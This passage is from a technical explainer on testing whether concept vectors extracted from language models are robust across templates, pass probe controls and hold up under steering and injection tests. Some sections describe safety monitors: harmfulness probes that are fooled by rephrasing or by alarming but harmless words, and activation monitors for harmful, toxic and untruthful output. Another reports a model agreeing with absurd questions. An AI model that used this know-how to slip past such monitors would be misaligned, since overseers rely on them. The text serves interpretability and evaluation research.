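A scale or hierarchy built from one template may reflect the template as much as the model. If "Tell me about bread." and a multiple-choice question about bread produce vectors in unrelated directions, neither vector can represent bread in general. To check for this, a researcher has to extract the same concepts with different wordings and compare the results.

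### The cross-template test

The test needs a set of concepts that includes some closely related ones, such as bread and cake, and at least three different kinds of template. One could be an open question in English, another the same question in French, and the third a multiple-choice question. The model, layer and token position should stay the same, because changing any of them also changes the vector. The researcher also runs the baseline words through every template and subtracts each template's baseline average from the concept vectors it produces.

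The French template is useful because "bread" and "pain" are different tokens, so shared spelling can't explain any agreement between their vectors. The sentence around the word must also be French, or the model may treat "pain" as the English word.

The researcher then computes two averages for each concept $c$ and a related concept $d$:

$$W = \operatorname*{mean}_{s \neq t}\ \cos(\mathbf{v}_{c,s}, \mathbf{v}_{c,t}), \qquad B = \operatorname*{mean}_{t}\ \cos(\mathbf{v}_{c,t}, \mathbf{v}_{d,t})$$

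Here $\mathbf{v}_{c,t}$ is the vector for concept $c$ from template $t$. $W$ measures how similar the vectors for one concept are across templates, and $B$ measures how similar two concepts are under the same template. If the vectors mainly represent concepts, $W$ should be well above $B$. These are invented results for two extraction methods:

| Comparison | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
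| Bread: English question and French question | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Bread: English question and multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Bread: French question and multiple choice | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| **Same concept, average ($W$)** | **0.75** | **0.31** |
| Bread and cake: English question | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Bread and cake: French question | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Bread and cake: multiple choice | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| **Different concepts, average ($B$)** | **0.38** | **0.54** |

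The first method passes, but the second fails. Its vectors stay similar after translation but not after the change to multiple choice. The individual cosines show, as the averages alone would not, that the multiple-choice vector for bread is much closer to the one for cake than to the vectors for bread from the other two templates.

Comparing bread with cake is a harder test than comparing it with brick or justice. Baseline subtraction brings the average cosine between unrelated concepts close to zero, so nearly any positive $W$ would exceed it. Individual pairs vary so much in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that a cosine of 0.3 between two different concepts is not unusual, so a cosine of 0.3 between two vectors for bread would be poor evidence of a stable representation.

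A method can fail this test and still be good enough for some purposes. If one template rotates all the vectors relative to another, the cosines across templates will be low, but bread will be as close to cake under one template as under the other. For a hierarchy or a conceptual space, it may be enough to correlate the two lists of similarities between concepts, as Xu and colleagues did when they varied the examples in their prompts. That comparison also works for a model's answers, such as GPT-3's, where features, ratings and triplets implied different similarities. A direction for monitoring or steering has to pass the stricter test, because it must work on text that doesn't follow the template.

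### Separating wording from noise

Two vectors for the same concept can differ because each comes from too few texts. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. A language model wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, and the vector was the difference between the two averages. This cost about $0.48 per pair.

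| Stories per side | Cosine between independently extracted vectors | Accuracy at classifying new stories (median AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.81–0.93 |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.985–0.997 |

The ranges cover three models. With eight stories, two vectors for the same concept from the same kind of text had a cosine similarity below 0.5. A researcher who got 0.4 between vectors from two different templates might therefore blame the wording for a difference caused by the small sample.

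If each template has its own texts, one can correct the observed cosine for noise by dividing it by $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, where $r_1$ is the cosine between independent extractions with the first template and $r_2$ is the same measure for the second. With an observed cosine of 0.40 and both $r$ values at 0.43, the corrected cosine is 0.93, so the templates would agree almost perfectly. The formula assumes that the two vectors have unrelated noise. It doesn't apply when both templates contain the same texts, because the vectors then share much of their noise. The simplest solution is to use more texts. Two vectors from separate halves of the full set of stories had a cosine of at least 0.994.

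The table also shows that classification is an easier test than agreement in direction. Vectors extracted from eight stories per side separated new stories fairly well, even though they pointed in quite different directions. When Scherbakov and colleagues left one language out of the extraction and classified stories in that language, the median AUROC was at least 0.997. This shows that the vectors are useful in a new language, but not that each language would give the same vector.

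### Cases where the directions held

Scherbakov and colleagues also passed each story to the model in five formats, including the story alone, the story as a user's message, and the story as the assistant's reply to a request. In Qwen3-8B, the average cosine similarity between vectors from different formats was about 0.92–0.97.

Two features of the design help explain such close agreement. The vector came only from story tokens after the first 50, so the introduction could affect it only indirectly. Both sides of a pair had the same introduction, so much of its effect would cancel in the subtraction. The result shows that the text around a long passage matters little, but it is less informative about a template like "Tell me about {word}.", where the wording makes up most of the input.

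In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found directions for concepts such as "knife" and "gasoline" in vision-language-action models, which control a robot based on camera images and an instruction. Their method weakens the dangerous concepts when the model seems about to do something unsafe. To check that the directions didn't depend on the prompt's wording, they extracted them again from several families of sentences, such as "move the knife to ..." and "pick up the knife and ...". Directions for the same concept from different families were much more similar than directions for different concepts from the same family.

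The safety system also performed about equally well with either of two families of sentences. Attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time with one and 8.7% with the other, and the robot completed 75.6% and 74.9% of its tasks, respectively. Only the small differences between the families are informative, because the task scores don't match the 59.2% that the main results give for the same model and benchmark. Both families consisted of commands to handle a named object, so the directions might not hold for a question about knives or a warning not to touch one.

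*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports a borderline result. The researchers trained linear probes on different image sets that represented the same visual concept, then compared the probes' weights. For two sets about an object's orientation, the cosine was at most 0.20, which was usually higher than for different concepts but far lower than for the other matching pairs. Probe weights make this a demanding test because, as with the colour probes, they also depend on what each probe has to cancel out. The comparison would be worth repeating with differences between averages.

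### Different directions with similar effects

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found much less agreement. The experiments tested an older model, Llama 2-7B-Chat, on 36 datasets of two-choice questions, with each dataset covering one behaviour. In a dataset about short-sightedness, for example, the model chooses between $10 now and $100 after a week. The usual method adds the short-sighted answer to one copy of the question and the patient answer to another, then takes the difference between the two hidden states at the answer token. The steering vector is the average of these differences over many questions.

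Braun varied three parts of the prompt: whether it already contained the answer, whether an instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and whether five worked examples came first. This gave seven usable combinations, since a prompt with none of the three gives no contrast to measure. Each vector came from 250 questions. Vectors from two samples of that size with the same type of prompt had a cosine similarity above 0.99, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between prompt types.

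The cosines between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The highest, 0.61–0.86, were among the three types that combined a given answer with an instruction, examples or both. Part of the spread comes from the token position. Braun read the hidden state where the model was about to choose an answer if the prompt didn't give one, and at the end of the answer if it did, so the model was computing different things. But the three types without a given answer, which were all read before the model chose, still had cosines of only 0.32–0.44 with one another.

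Yet all seven types had similar average effects. Each made the intended answers more likely on average, and none was consistently the best.

Vectors can differ in direction and still have similar effects because a model's choice depends on only some parts of what one adds. For a small change, the effect of adding $\mathbf{s}$ to the hidden state is approximately $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{s}$, where $\mathbf{g}$ describes how sensitive the answer is to each entry. The sensitivities vary from question to question. Suppose one prompt gives the vector (1, 3, 0) and another gives (1, 0, 3). Their cosine is only 0.1, but across these three questions they have the same average effect:

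| Question | Sensitivity | Effect of (1, 3, 0) | Effect of (1, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| Second | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| Third | (1, −1, −1) | −2 | −2 |
| **Average** | **(1, 0, 0)** | **1** | **1** |

The vectors share only their first entry, which is also the only one that matters on average. The other entries help on some questions and hurt on others.

Braun's results show the same pattern. Across datasets, how well steering worked had a correlation above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. On individual questions the correlations were much lower, and the vectors from prompts with only worked examples were often negatively correlated with the rest. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of all questions. Two vectors with the same average effect can therefore affect individual questions differently.

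Braun attributes this unreliability more to the dataset than to the template. The share of questions on which steering backfired ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets, but only from 29% to 43% between prompt types. A dataset that was hard to steer with one prompt type was usually hard to steer with all of them. In the datasets that were easy to steer, the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions, and the hidden states for the two answers were well separated. Braun concludes that some behaviours have no single direction in the model. In that case, each template gives a different straight-line approximation to something more complicated, which better wording can't fix.

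The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that datasets differ. Each behaviour had only one dataset, so a set of ambiguous or badly written questions would look just like a behaviour that the model represents in a complicated way. A second set of questions about the same behaviour could help separate the two. All the test questions also ended just before the answer letter, which may have favoured some prompt types.

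One of Braun's findings is a reason for caution when judging a vector by its consistency under a single template. Adding an instruction made the differences for individual questions agree much more closely, and with an instruction but no given answer, ten questions were enough for a nearly stable vector in most datasets. But these vectors steered no better. The differences likely agreed more because the same instruction appears before every question and so contributes equally to each difference.

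### Function vectors and concept vectors

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for parts of a model that represent a concept the same way across prompt formats. Their seven concepts are relations and transformations, such as "opposite of", "category of" and "past tense of". They wrote 50 prompts for each concept in each of three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. Every prompt contained a few solved examples and a final item for the model to answer. They tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

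Opiełka and colleagues built vectors from attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has many heads, and each head adds its own output to the hidden state. They used two methods to choose a few heads, and in both cases summed the chosen heads' outputs at the prompt's last token.

A function vector uses the heads that contribute most to the right answer. The researchers found these heads with activation patching. They ran the model on normal prompts, such as hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?, and saved each head's average output. They then changed the examples to obscure the relation (house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?). They inserted one head's saved output into the run with the changed examples and measured how much the probability of "dirty" rose.

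In the researchers' narrower sense, a concept vector uses the heads whose outputs are most similar for prompts about the same relation. For each head, they made a table of the cosines between its outputs for every pair of the 1,050 prompts. They made a second table with a 1 for each pair that shared a relation and a 0 for every other pair, regardless of format. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables.

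The two methods had no top-five heads in common in any of the four models, although both chose heads at similar depths.

The function vectors failed the cross-template test. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for the same relation were almost at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90. The concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though their average cosine of 0.55 within a format type suggests they still contained some information about format. Opiełka and colleagues compared the raw outputs, so subtracting each format's average might have removed some of the function vectors' dependence on format. The concept vectors also did better partly because the researchers built them from heads whose outputs were consistent across these same formats.

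The steering experiments are a more independent check. The prompts mixed examples of one relation with examples of translation from English to French, and the researchers added a vector to push the model towards the first relation. In one prompt, the last word was "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most when the researchers added a vector for "opposite of":

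| Prompts used to extract the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 points |
| English, multiple choice | An opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 points |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore encoded both the relation and the language, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly encoded the format of answering with a bracketed letter.

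Across the models and relations, function vectors generally steered more strongly than concept vectors when the extraction and test prompts had the same format, but concept vectors were more consistent when the format changed. Concept vectors could strengthen a relation that was already in the prompt, but they couldn't introduce one, and they had little effect on prompts without examples. Steering strength is therefore a poor guide to whether a vector represents a concept independently of its wording, since part of that strength may come from information about the format of the expected answer.

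### Earlier evidence from fill-in-the-blank questions

Researchers first met this problem when they used fill-in-the-blank sentences to test BERT and similar models for knowledge. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (Shaier, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) compared fixed templates with sentences from real text, using 16 models and ten datasets, four with templates and six with natural text. Two of the collections had both versions of the same facts. Average accuracy was 21% with natural text and 11% with templates in one, and 9.4% and 2.5% in the other.

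The abstract reports a drop in accuracy of up to 42% (meaning percentage points). This is the drop for BERT Large, which the text says goes from 72% with natural sentences to 30% with templates. But the full results list 56% for natural sentences, which would make the drop 26 points.

The wording may not explain the whole drop, because a natural sentence often contains extra clues, such as the town where someone was born, while the template has only the person's name. But the templates also changed the models' ranking. On one collection, RoBERTa-base ranked 12th of 16 with natural text and 7th with templates. Models also tended to give the same answer for different people when the template stayed the same. This effect resembles the shared component that a template adds to every hidden state, but it had not been subtracted from the answers.

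Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Paraphrases*, separated the effect of wording from that of extra information. They generated about 34 million prompts that added a hint about the type of the subject or answer, either in its own clause ("Paris is a city and is the capital of ...") or attached to the noun ("The city Paris is the capital of ..."). On the largest set of facts from Wikidata, BERT's accuracy was 27.9% without a hint. A hint about the type of answer raised it to 36.5% when placed in its own clause but lowered it to 26.3% when attached to the noun. The researchers usually chose the hint that made the right answer most likely, which inflates the gain. But they did this for both wordings, so the difference of about ten points suggests that grammar alone can decide whether a hint helps.

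### How many templates, and when to average

Three templates are a reasonable minimum, and five are better if the result matters. Variety matters more than number. Braun's vectors would have looked fairly stable across the most similar prompts, but the full set of seven showed that they weren't. At least one template should change the answer format, and one should change the language or replace the concept's name with a definition.

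If the vectors agree moderately well, averaging them across templates reduces what is specific to each. Suppose all the vectors have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of $r$. Each can then be split into a part that all of them share and a part of its own, with the separate parts at right angles to one another. The cosine between the average of $T$ vectors and the shared part is

$$\sqrt{\frac{Tr}{1+(T-1)r}}$$

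| Cosine between templates | 1 template | 3 templates | 5 templates | 10 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

At 0.9, one template is nearly as good as ten. At 0.5, averaging five makes a large difference. At 0.1, even averaging ten leaves much of the template-specific part in the vector, so it makes more sense to find out which change of wording causes the disagreement. When the templates fall into groups, as in the failed example with bread, the researcher should average within each group first so that two similar questions don't outweigh the single multiple-choice template.

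Averaging isn't always the best choice for steering. If the vector only has to work in one format, Opiełka and colleagues' results support extracting it from prompts in that format. If it has to work in several, the researcher should test it in each and look at individual prompts as well as the average.

A report of the test should give the exact templates, the token position, the layer and the number of texts. It should also give $W$ and $B$, the lowest cosine between the vectors from any two templates, and the cosine between independent extractions with the same template. It should name the concepts that failed, since an average over hundreds of concepts can hide them. Passing the test shows only that the vector is stable. Templates that all contain the word "bread" could produce similar vectors because of the word itself, so a stable vector still needs probe controls and injection tests.

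## Testing whether the vector stands for the intended concept

A vector for "dangerous" that actually represents weapons could pass every rewording test in the previous section. Researchers can check for this with probes, by steering, or by testing whether the vector has the right relations to other concepts, but a wrong vector can pass any of these tests too.

### What probe controls can rule out

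*What are They Thinking?* applied several controls to probes for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation. GPT-4o used sentences from old books as patterns and wrote two new texts from each, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, the text with the concept has a man announcing that he aims to reach a million followers, and the other has a woman posting that she needs the followers to see something. Because both texts follow the same pattern, sentence structure should not reveal which one contains the concept.

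At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe was right 91% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the labels or scrambled the input in the training data, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. They also used PCA to reduce the hidden states from 4,096 dimensions to 80, which leaves a probe less room to memorise, and accuracy was still 80%.

However, a probe reached 87% using only the average of the input-layer vectors, which can encode which words occur but not how they fit together. The probe probably identified the concept from words like "aim". Shuffling the labels can't reveal this problem, because it breaks the labels' link to those words as well as to the concept. The shuffling test shows that a probe hasn't just memorised its examples, but it doesn't show which real pattern the probe has found.

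An untrained model, like the image encoder described earlier, is a useful second control. An untrained language model still gives each token its own vector, so a probe trained on those vectors can detect particular words. If that probe does nearly as well as one on the trained model, the words in the examples may explain most of the result. A classifier that only counts words can check for this with even less compute.

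*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes for harmful requests with classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases. On new examples from the datasets used in training, the probes were over 98% accurate in seven models, and the count-based classifiers were mostly above 95%.

The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless, while keeping the grammar. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Finally, they had it reword the harmless versions. These are the results for one probe on Llama-3.1-8B:

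| Test requests | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 99.5% |
| Harmless content, original phrasing | 20.6% |
| Harmless content, new phrasing | 96.0% |

The probe flagged about 80% of harmless requests that were phrased like harmful ones. Probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

The probes also did badly on new datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4% accurate on its own data but detected only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so this score partly depends on the probe's threshold. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the probe still ranked these requests above harmless ones, but AUROC would.

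The researchers conclude that the probes learned phrasing and trigger words. This doesn't show that the models lack a representation of harmfulness. The training data had few harmless requests that sounded like harmful ones, so phrasing predicted the labels about as well as harmfulness did. A probe trained on similarly phrased requests about both bread and bombs might find a different direction.

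### Dangerous things that are not weapons

A more informative control uses examples where either the concept or its usual companion is present without the other. In *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) looked for such examples to test word2vec embeddings. They collected words close to the known examples of a property and asked people whether the property applied. The set for "dangerous" included imitation pistols and zebras, which aren't dangerous, and cocaine, which is dangerous but not a weapon.

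They compared linear probes with a simpler method that accepts the words nearest to the average of the positive examples. For "dangerous", the simpler method found mostly weapons and no animals. The probe also recognised cocaine and hepatitis C, and it distinguished the rhinoceros from the zebra. The table shows F1 scores, with a last column calculated from the numbers of positive and negative examples:

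| Property | Nearest to the average | Linear probe | Always answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Has wheels | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Made of wood | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Red | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The probe for "dangerous" scores much higher than the simpler method, but only 0.10 higher than answering yes every time. That would score 0.76, because 131 of the 215 words are dangerous. The individual examples are therefore better evidence than the overall score.

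The lead for "made of wood" is much larger but misleading for another reason. Sommerauer and Fokkens point out that many of the negative examples were animals and food. A probe could do well by separating those categories from everything else, as the sweetness probes discussed earlier may have done by detecting food.

To see how an overall score can hide this, suppose a test set has 100 words:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
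|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 40 | 5 |
| Not a weapon | 10 | 45 |

A probe that detects only weapons would correctly classify 85 words as dangerous or not. It would misclassify the other 15, which name something dangerous or a weapon but not both, so the score on those 15 should be reported separately.

Holding out random words is a weak test of a probe for danger, because a probe trained on "rifle" and "pistol" can easily classify "revolver". A harder test holds out whole categories, for example by training on weapons and animals and testing on drugs and diseases. A probe that passes has detected something that different kinds of dangerous things share, but passing doesn't show that the model uses this information.

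### Adding the vector and asking what it is

For vectors from "Tell me about {word}.", the best-known steering test asks the model itself what the researchers added.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told Claude models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The injection started just before the question and continued throughout the reply. A trial succeeded only if the model replied coherently, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

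The success rate of about 20% mentioned earlier is based on this standard. In 100 trials without an injection, Claude Opus 4.1 never reported one. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

The vectors could have made the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by adding them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also have claimed to detect an injection because the prompt gave it no other opening to mention the injected concept, such as bread. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected no injection, and the success rate was still 18%.

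Opus 4.1 also detected random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, though these had to be much longer than the concept vectors. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength. Random and reversed vectors have no obvious meaning, so a model's report of detecting a vector is not evidence that the vector represents a concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measures detection and naming separately for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B. It measures naming by starting the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and letting the model finish the sentence. At the paper's main layer and injection strength, the model detected about 39% of the injections. It completed the sentence correctly in about 58% of trials in a sample of 100 concepts.

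Detection was most common when the researchers injected the vector in the middle layers, whereas naming improved towards the last layers. They point out that this improvement is unsurprising, because a vector for bread can directly raise the score of the token "bread" there. A correct name shows that the vector is connected to the word, but the vector may contain little about what bread is.

A failure to detect an injection isn't good evidence against a vector. Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time but never detected "monuments". The researchers then trained a single extra vector to improve the model's reports, and tested it on concepts left out of that training. The model both detected and named the concept about 55 percentage points more often, with no false positives. The concept vectors hadn't changed, so many of the earlier failures must have come from how the model responded to them.

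The test also depends on how the model was trained. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported an injection in 42% of trials that had none, about as often as in trials with an injection, so its answers were useless for judging a vector.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that something unusual has happened without knowing what it was. They injected vectors for 821 concepts into two large open-weight models. The percentages exclude incoherent replies, and the best layer for detection could differ from the best layer for naming:

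| Model | Detected, best layer | Named correctly, best layer | Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant and concrete words, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects an anomaly and then guesses the concept. They attribute correct answers to ordinary steering, in which the vector makes the model more likely to talk about the concept.

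Their other experiments support this account. When they stopped adding the vector to Qwen before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in the later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply, after 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, while wrong ones came after about 12.

Another experiment replaced the model's earlier reply of "Ok." with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." This improved naming more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 points for naming and 11.4 for detection.

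Some of Qwen's detections may come from a tendency to agree with strange questions. At one of the settings where the test worked best, 29% of trials had Qwen reporting that it felt it had hands. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered yes in 16% of trials. Qwen detected actual injections more often than it gave either of these answers, but the controls show that the wording of the question strongly affects the results.

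The Gemma results suggest that content plays some part in detection. Some of the features that helped trigger detection were specific to the concept, such as one for geological terms when the concept was granite. Still, both studies found that detection and naming rely on largely separate processes.

A yes when the model is asked about an injection shows little about what the vector represents. A correct name shows that the vector makes the concept's name more likely, but the answer "apple" isn't evidence that the vector represents apples. A test that doesn't ask about injections would be more informative. For example, one could add the bread vector while the model writes a shopping list, then count mentions of "bread", "toast" and "flour". For comparison, one could repeat the test with a vector for cake and with a random vector of equal length. If only "bread" becomes more common, the vector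 probably represents the word. If mentions of cakes and biscuits increase just as much as mentions of bread, it probably represents baked goods.

Steering can also fail when the vector is right. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupts itself and returns to the original question while the steering continues. A weak effect may therefore come from the model correcting itself. Very strong steering produces garbled text, so it makes sense to try several strengths. A steering failure also doesn't invalidate a good probe result, as the colour experiments showed.

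### Searching by relations

A probe needs labels, which may not exist for something like a model's own beliefs. Hänni and colleagues propose searching for a concept by the relations it must satisfy. They borrow the idea from Ramsification, a philosophical method for defining the new terms in a theory. For example, "electron" and "charge" would refer to whatever makes statements such as "electrons have charge" true as often as possible. In a neural network, they limit the search to features that can be read simply from its activations.

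The main example is truth, which Burns, Ye and colleagues had already searched for in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). If a statement is true, its negation is false. The method therefore looks for a feature that gives each statement $s$ a score $p(s)$ between 0 and 1, and its negation $\neg s$ the opposite score. It minimises the average over many statements of

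$$\bigl(p(s) - (1 - p(\neg s))\bigr)^2 + \min\bigl(p(s),\, p(\neg s)\bigr)^2$$

The first term is 0 when the two scores add up to 1. The second term rules out the easy solution of scoring everything 0.5. Neither term requires statements to be labeled true or false.

Unfortunately, several other features satisfy the relation equally well:

| What the feature tracks | "Paris is in France" | "Paris is not in France" | "Rome is in France" | "Rome is not in France" | Average loss |
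|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Falsehood | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The word "not" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A few labelled statements can distinguish truth from falsehood. To remove the effect of the word "not", Burns and colleagues subtracted one average from the statements and another from the negations, a form of baseline subtraction. Features other than truth that also reverse under negation are harder to exclude. For example, "The film was good" and "the film was not good" have opposite sentiments, and whether most people believe a statement reverses in much the same way as whether it is true.

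The search found a feature that correlated fairly well with truth. Hänni suggests making the search more selective by adding more rules of logic. For example, if the model treats "A" and "if A, then B" as true, it should also treat "B" as true. However, language models may not interpret "if" in an ordinary sentence the way a logician would.

Adding more relations doesn't always help, because other features may satisfy them too. For example, a search for a model's preferences could look for a feature whose value for a lottery is the average of its values for the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Any quantity can be averaged this way. A lottery with equal chances of a 2 kg prize and a 10 kg prize has an expected weight of 6 kg, so a feature for weight would pass the test as easily as one for how much the model values the prizes. Hänni acknowledges this limit and expects that some convoluted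 feature will usually fit any list of relations. Apart from the search for truth and some earlier work that fits the same framework, the proposals were untested when the post appeared.

Relations are therefore more useful for rejecting a vector than for confirming one. A sweetness direction that ranks lemon above chocolate cake is clearly wrong, but a bread vector that is closer to cake than to brick could just as well represent baked goods. Checking whether meaningless concepts satisfy the relation also helps, because the right angles between general and specific concepts, described earlier, appeared even for categories made of random objects.

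### Recursive feature machines

A template needs only a concept's name, while supervised methods need labelled examples. Researchers can also use those labels to measure how well the vector predicts the concept. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) describes a study in *Science* by Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who extracted vectors for 512 concepts with an algorithm called the recursive feature machine. Finding a concept took fewer than 500 examples and under a minute on one graphics processor.

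The concepts included fears, moods and personas. For "conspiracy theorist", the researchers would use 100 prompts clearly related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*.

The algorithm first fits a predictor, which gives each hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ a score for the concept by comparing it with the hidden states $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_n$ of the labelled prompts:

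$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_i)^{\top} M (\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_i)}}{L}\right)$$

The weights $a_i$ come from fitting the labels, and $L$ sets how quickly a prompt's influence falls with distance. The matrix $M$ determines how much each direction counts towards that distance. $M$ starts as the identity matrix, so all directions initially count equally.

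The algorithm then calculates the gradient $\nabla f(\mathbf{x}_i)$ for each prompt, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and updates the matrix:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\nabla f(\mathbf{x}_i)^{\top}$$

The matrix $M$ is called the average gradient outer product. The algorithm fits the predictor again, giving more weight to directions that strongly affect the score. After several rounds, the concept vector is the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction in which the score changes most.

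Suppose two prompts have gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Their average is (0, 1) because the first entries cancel. The matrix $M$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its top eigenvector is (1, 0). The algorithm can therefore find a direction that affects the score even if moving along it raises the score for some prompts and lowers it for others.

The vector's sign is arbitrary, as with PCA. The follow-up study *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) chooses the sign using the correlation with the labels. When the effect differs between prompts, as in the example, that correlation may be close to zero. Adding the vector may then have no consistent effect with either sign.

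Beaglehole and colleagues tested the vectors as monitors for harmful requests to AI agents, toxic chats and untruthful answers. These are the F1 scores for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | Harmful requests | Toxic chats | Untruthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine, layers combined by linear regression | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.905 |
| Linear regression, layers combined by linear regression | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.906 |
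| Asking Llama directly | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.892 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

Both methods that read the activations did much better than questioning on the first two tasks. The recursive feature machine had no clear advantage over ordinary linear regression, which suggests most of the gain came from having labels and access to the activations. GPT-4o's score of 0.127 is so low that the way the researchers questioned it may partly explain the result. All the methods did about equally well on untruthful answers.

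The algorithm mattered more in some steering tests. When the researchers steered two smaller models to translate Python code into JavaScript, vectors from PCA produced no valid translations, and the recursive feature machine had the best average ratings. All the methods had similar ratings for translation between human languages.

Steering can reveal that a vector is too broad. In one example, researchers extracted vectors for the American football player Cam Newton and asked Llama-3.1-8B what "Newton" was known for. The model described his football career when steered with the vector from the recursive feature machine, but described a basketball champion with the Los Angeles Lakers when steered with the one from PCA. The PCA vector apparently represented something closer to "famous athlete" than to Cam Newton.

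These results don't show that supervised vectors represent concepts better than template vectors do, because the comparisons didn't include templates. Supervised vectors also depend on how the two sets of examples differ. In the follow-up study, only one set of prompts has a prefix, so part of the vector could represent the presence of a prefix rather than the concept. Prompts with prefixes for other concepts would be a better contrast.

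Labelled examples suit a monitor better than a template does. If a concept has both, the labelled examples can also test the template vector.

### A checklist for published extractions

How much each question matters depends on what the vector is for. A monitor has to work on new data, but its vector doesn't have to steer the model well. A claim about what a model represents needs support from several kinds of test.

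1. Which sense of the word did the researchers intend, and how did they decide borderline cases?
2. Do the vectors stay similar when the template, answer format or language changes?
3. Does the probe clearly beat a classifier that counts words, the same probe on an untrained model, and a guesser that always gives the same answer?
4. Did the researchers hold out whole categories or datasets, or only random examples from the same source?
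5. How does the probe score on cases where the concept and its usual companion come apart?
6. Did the researchers choose the layer and steering strength on different data from those they used for the final results?
7. Does steering with the vector do more than raise the probability of the concept's name, and does it work better than a random vector of the same length?
8. Does a vector for a closely related concept have a different effect?
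9. If the evidence is a relation between concepts, does the relation disappear for random or shuffled concepts?
10. Which concepts failed, and how many examples in the paper did the researchers pick by hand?

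## Combining extracted concepts

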